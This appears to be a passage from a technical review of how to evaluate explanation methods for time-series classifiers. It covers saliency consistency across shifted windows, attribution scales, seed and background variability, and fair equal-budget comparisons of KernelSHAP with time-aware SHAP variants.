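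Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested consistency across windows differently. They took windows from five single-variable datasets, such as electricity demand and heartbeats, and made three versions of each window by placing it early, in the middle and late in a larger grid of random noise. They trained three types of network on all three versions and compared how a saliency method ranked the same cells in each position. The table gives the range of average rank correlations (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) over the five datasets.

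| Network | Permuting inputs | Ablation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.95 |
| TCN | 0.00 to 0.48 | −0.03 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| Transformer | 0.04 to 0.15 | −0.11 to 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.32 |

The rankings for the TCN and the transformer were nearly unrelated. But the jumps were much larger than one step, and the noise around the window also changed position, so the study doesn't show how these networks behave when a real window slides.

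The high agreement for the LSTM is misleading, because explanations can agree and still be wrong. Balestra and colleagues found that the LSTM's maps put most of the importance on the last steps, regardless of where the real data were. On one electricity dataset, the permutation rankings had a correlation of 0.94, yet the top-ranked cells included at most 4% of the cells with real data. The running example shows how this can happen. Its gradient, $a^{T-t}$, rises towards the end of every window, so any two windows rank their shared steps identically, whatever the data.

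*CoLaX* (2026), which explains time-series classifiers, tested real shifts of one, two, three and five steps, keeping only the shifted series that got the same predicted class. The average rank correlation between explanations was 0.96, but the overlap between the sets of top-ranked steps was only 0.72. *CoLaX* suggests that the important patterns had only changed position, which could account for most of the loss. If the top 20 steps form a block that moves by three places, otherwise unchanged, the old and new blocks share 17 of their 23 distinct steps, an overlap of 0.74. The analyst should therefore shift the explanation back into alignment before comparing it.

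Attributions also need a common scale. Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2022), in *Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations*, made small changes to the early or late part of a window and measured how much the explanations changed. SmoothGrad looked less stable than LIME or integrated gradients, possibly only because its scores were larger. Any measure that rewards smoothness has the same problem. The measure in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) gives a perfect score of 1 to attributions that don't change from step to step, so a method that returned the same map for every window would get that score. The paper makes an exception for genuine events, where explanations should change abruptly.

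### Repeated runs and an equal budget

Methods that sample coalitions give slightly different attributions each time. The analyst can measure this variation by running the explanation about ten times on the same window, with the same background data and different random seeds. If a cell averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error after ten runs is 0.016, and the value the runs would converge to lies roughly between 0.01 and 0.09. The cell probably matters, but its rank among similar cells is uncertain. TimeSHAP's attributions in the bank-fraud study varied by about this much relative to their size.

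Explanations can also be unstable when the background data changes. Kim and Park explained one window from each of four datasets, using ten different background sets. KernelSHAP's maps varied most, and the maps from their own grouped method varied little. This comparison favours groups, because errors in neighbouring cells partly cancel when a method scores them together. It would be fairer to sum KernelSHAP's attributions over the same groups before comparing. Consistent results also don't prove accuracy, since integrated gradients gives the same answer every time, even when the baseline is badly chosen.

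The final comparison is with a flat method that gets the same amount of computation. Kim and Park gave all methods the same nominal budget, and with a budget of 50 on the electrical-transformer data the running times were very different:

| Method | Seconds per window | KernelSHAP samples possible in that time |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.026 | 50 |
| TSHAP | 0.465 | 890 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | 0.473 | 910 |
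| WindowSHAP | 0.534 | 1,030 |
| TimeSHAP | 2.001 | 3,850 |

The paper describes the budgets as equal numbers of model calls, but its algorithm measures the budget in random orders, each of which needs about one call per group. With 24 groups, 50 orders take about 1,200 calls. In the time GroupSegment-SHAP took, KernelSHAP could have drawn the 895 samples it needs for 896 cells, which might have narrowed the gap in the deletion test (26.5 against 10.3).

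Not every time-aware method beat KernelSHAP, which flattens the window. When Kim and Park added a correlated but irrelevant pattern to artificial data, KernelSHAP's overlap with the correct cells was 0.089. TimeSHAP, WindowSHAP and TSHAP scored slightly lower, at 0.082 or 0.083. GroupSegment-SHAP scored 0.451 on patterns that suited its groups.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (November 2026) also found a small difference when it masked top-ranked inputs in five types of network for hospital records. Temporal saliency rescaling takes more computation than ordinary integrated gradients and beat it on all five networks, but only by 0.003 to 0.013 on scores of 0.03 to 0.07, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. The paper's own method, which looks for separate features inside the network, scored best on four of the networks. On the fifth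 it scored 0.016, compared with 0.067 for integrated gradients.

For a fair test, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Time the time-aware method from start to finish, including any search for segments or matching windows. Report the training of a generator separately, since many explanations share it.
2. Give KernelSHAP as many samples as fit into that time, and switch off the default selection of ten inputs.
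3. Use the same replacement values for both, and add up the flat attributions over the same groups.
4. Include ablation and integrated gradients, which need few model calls and have often done well.
5. Score all the methods with at least two masking rules, and compare the differences with the spread over repeated runs.

If the time-aware method does better, this may be because it has fewer players rather than because it has the right ones. A comparison with the same number of random groups can separate the two explanations. Kim and Park assigned variables to groups at random for such a comparison, and groups of variables that depend on one another did better than the random groups on all four datasets.
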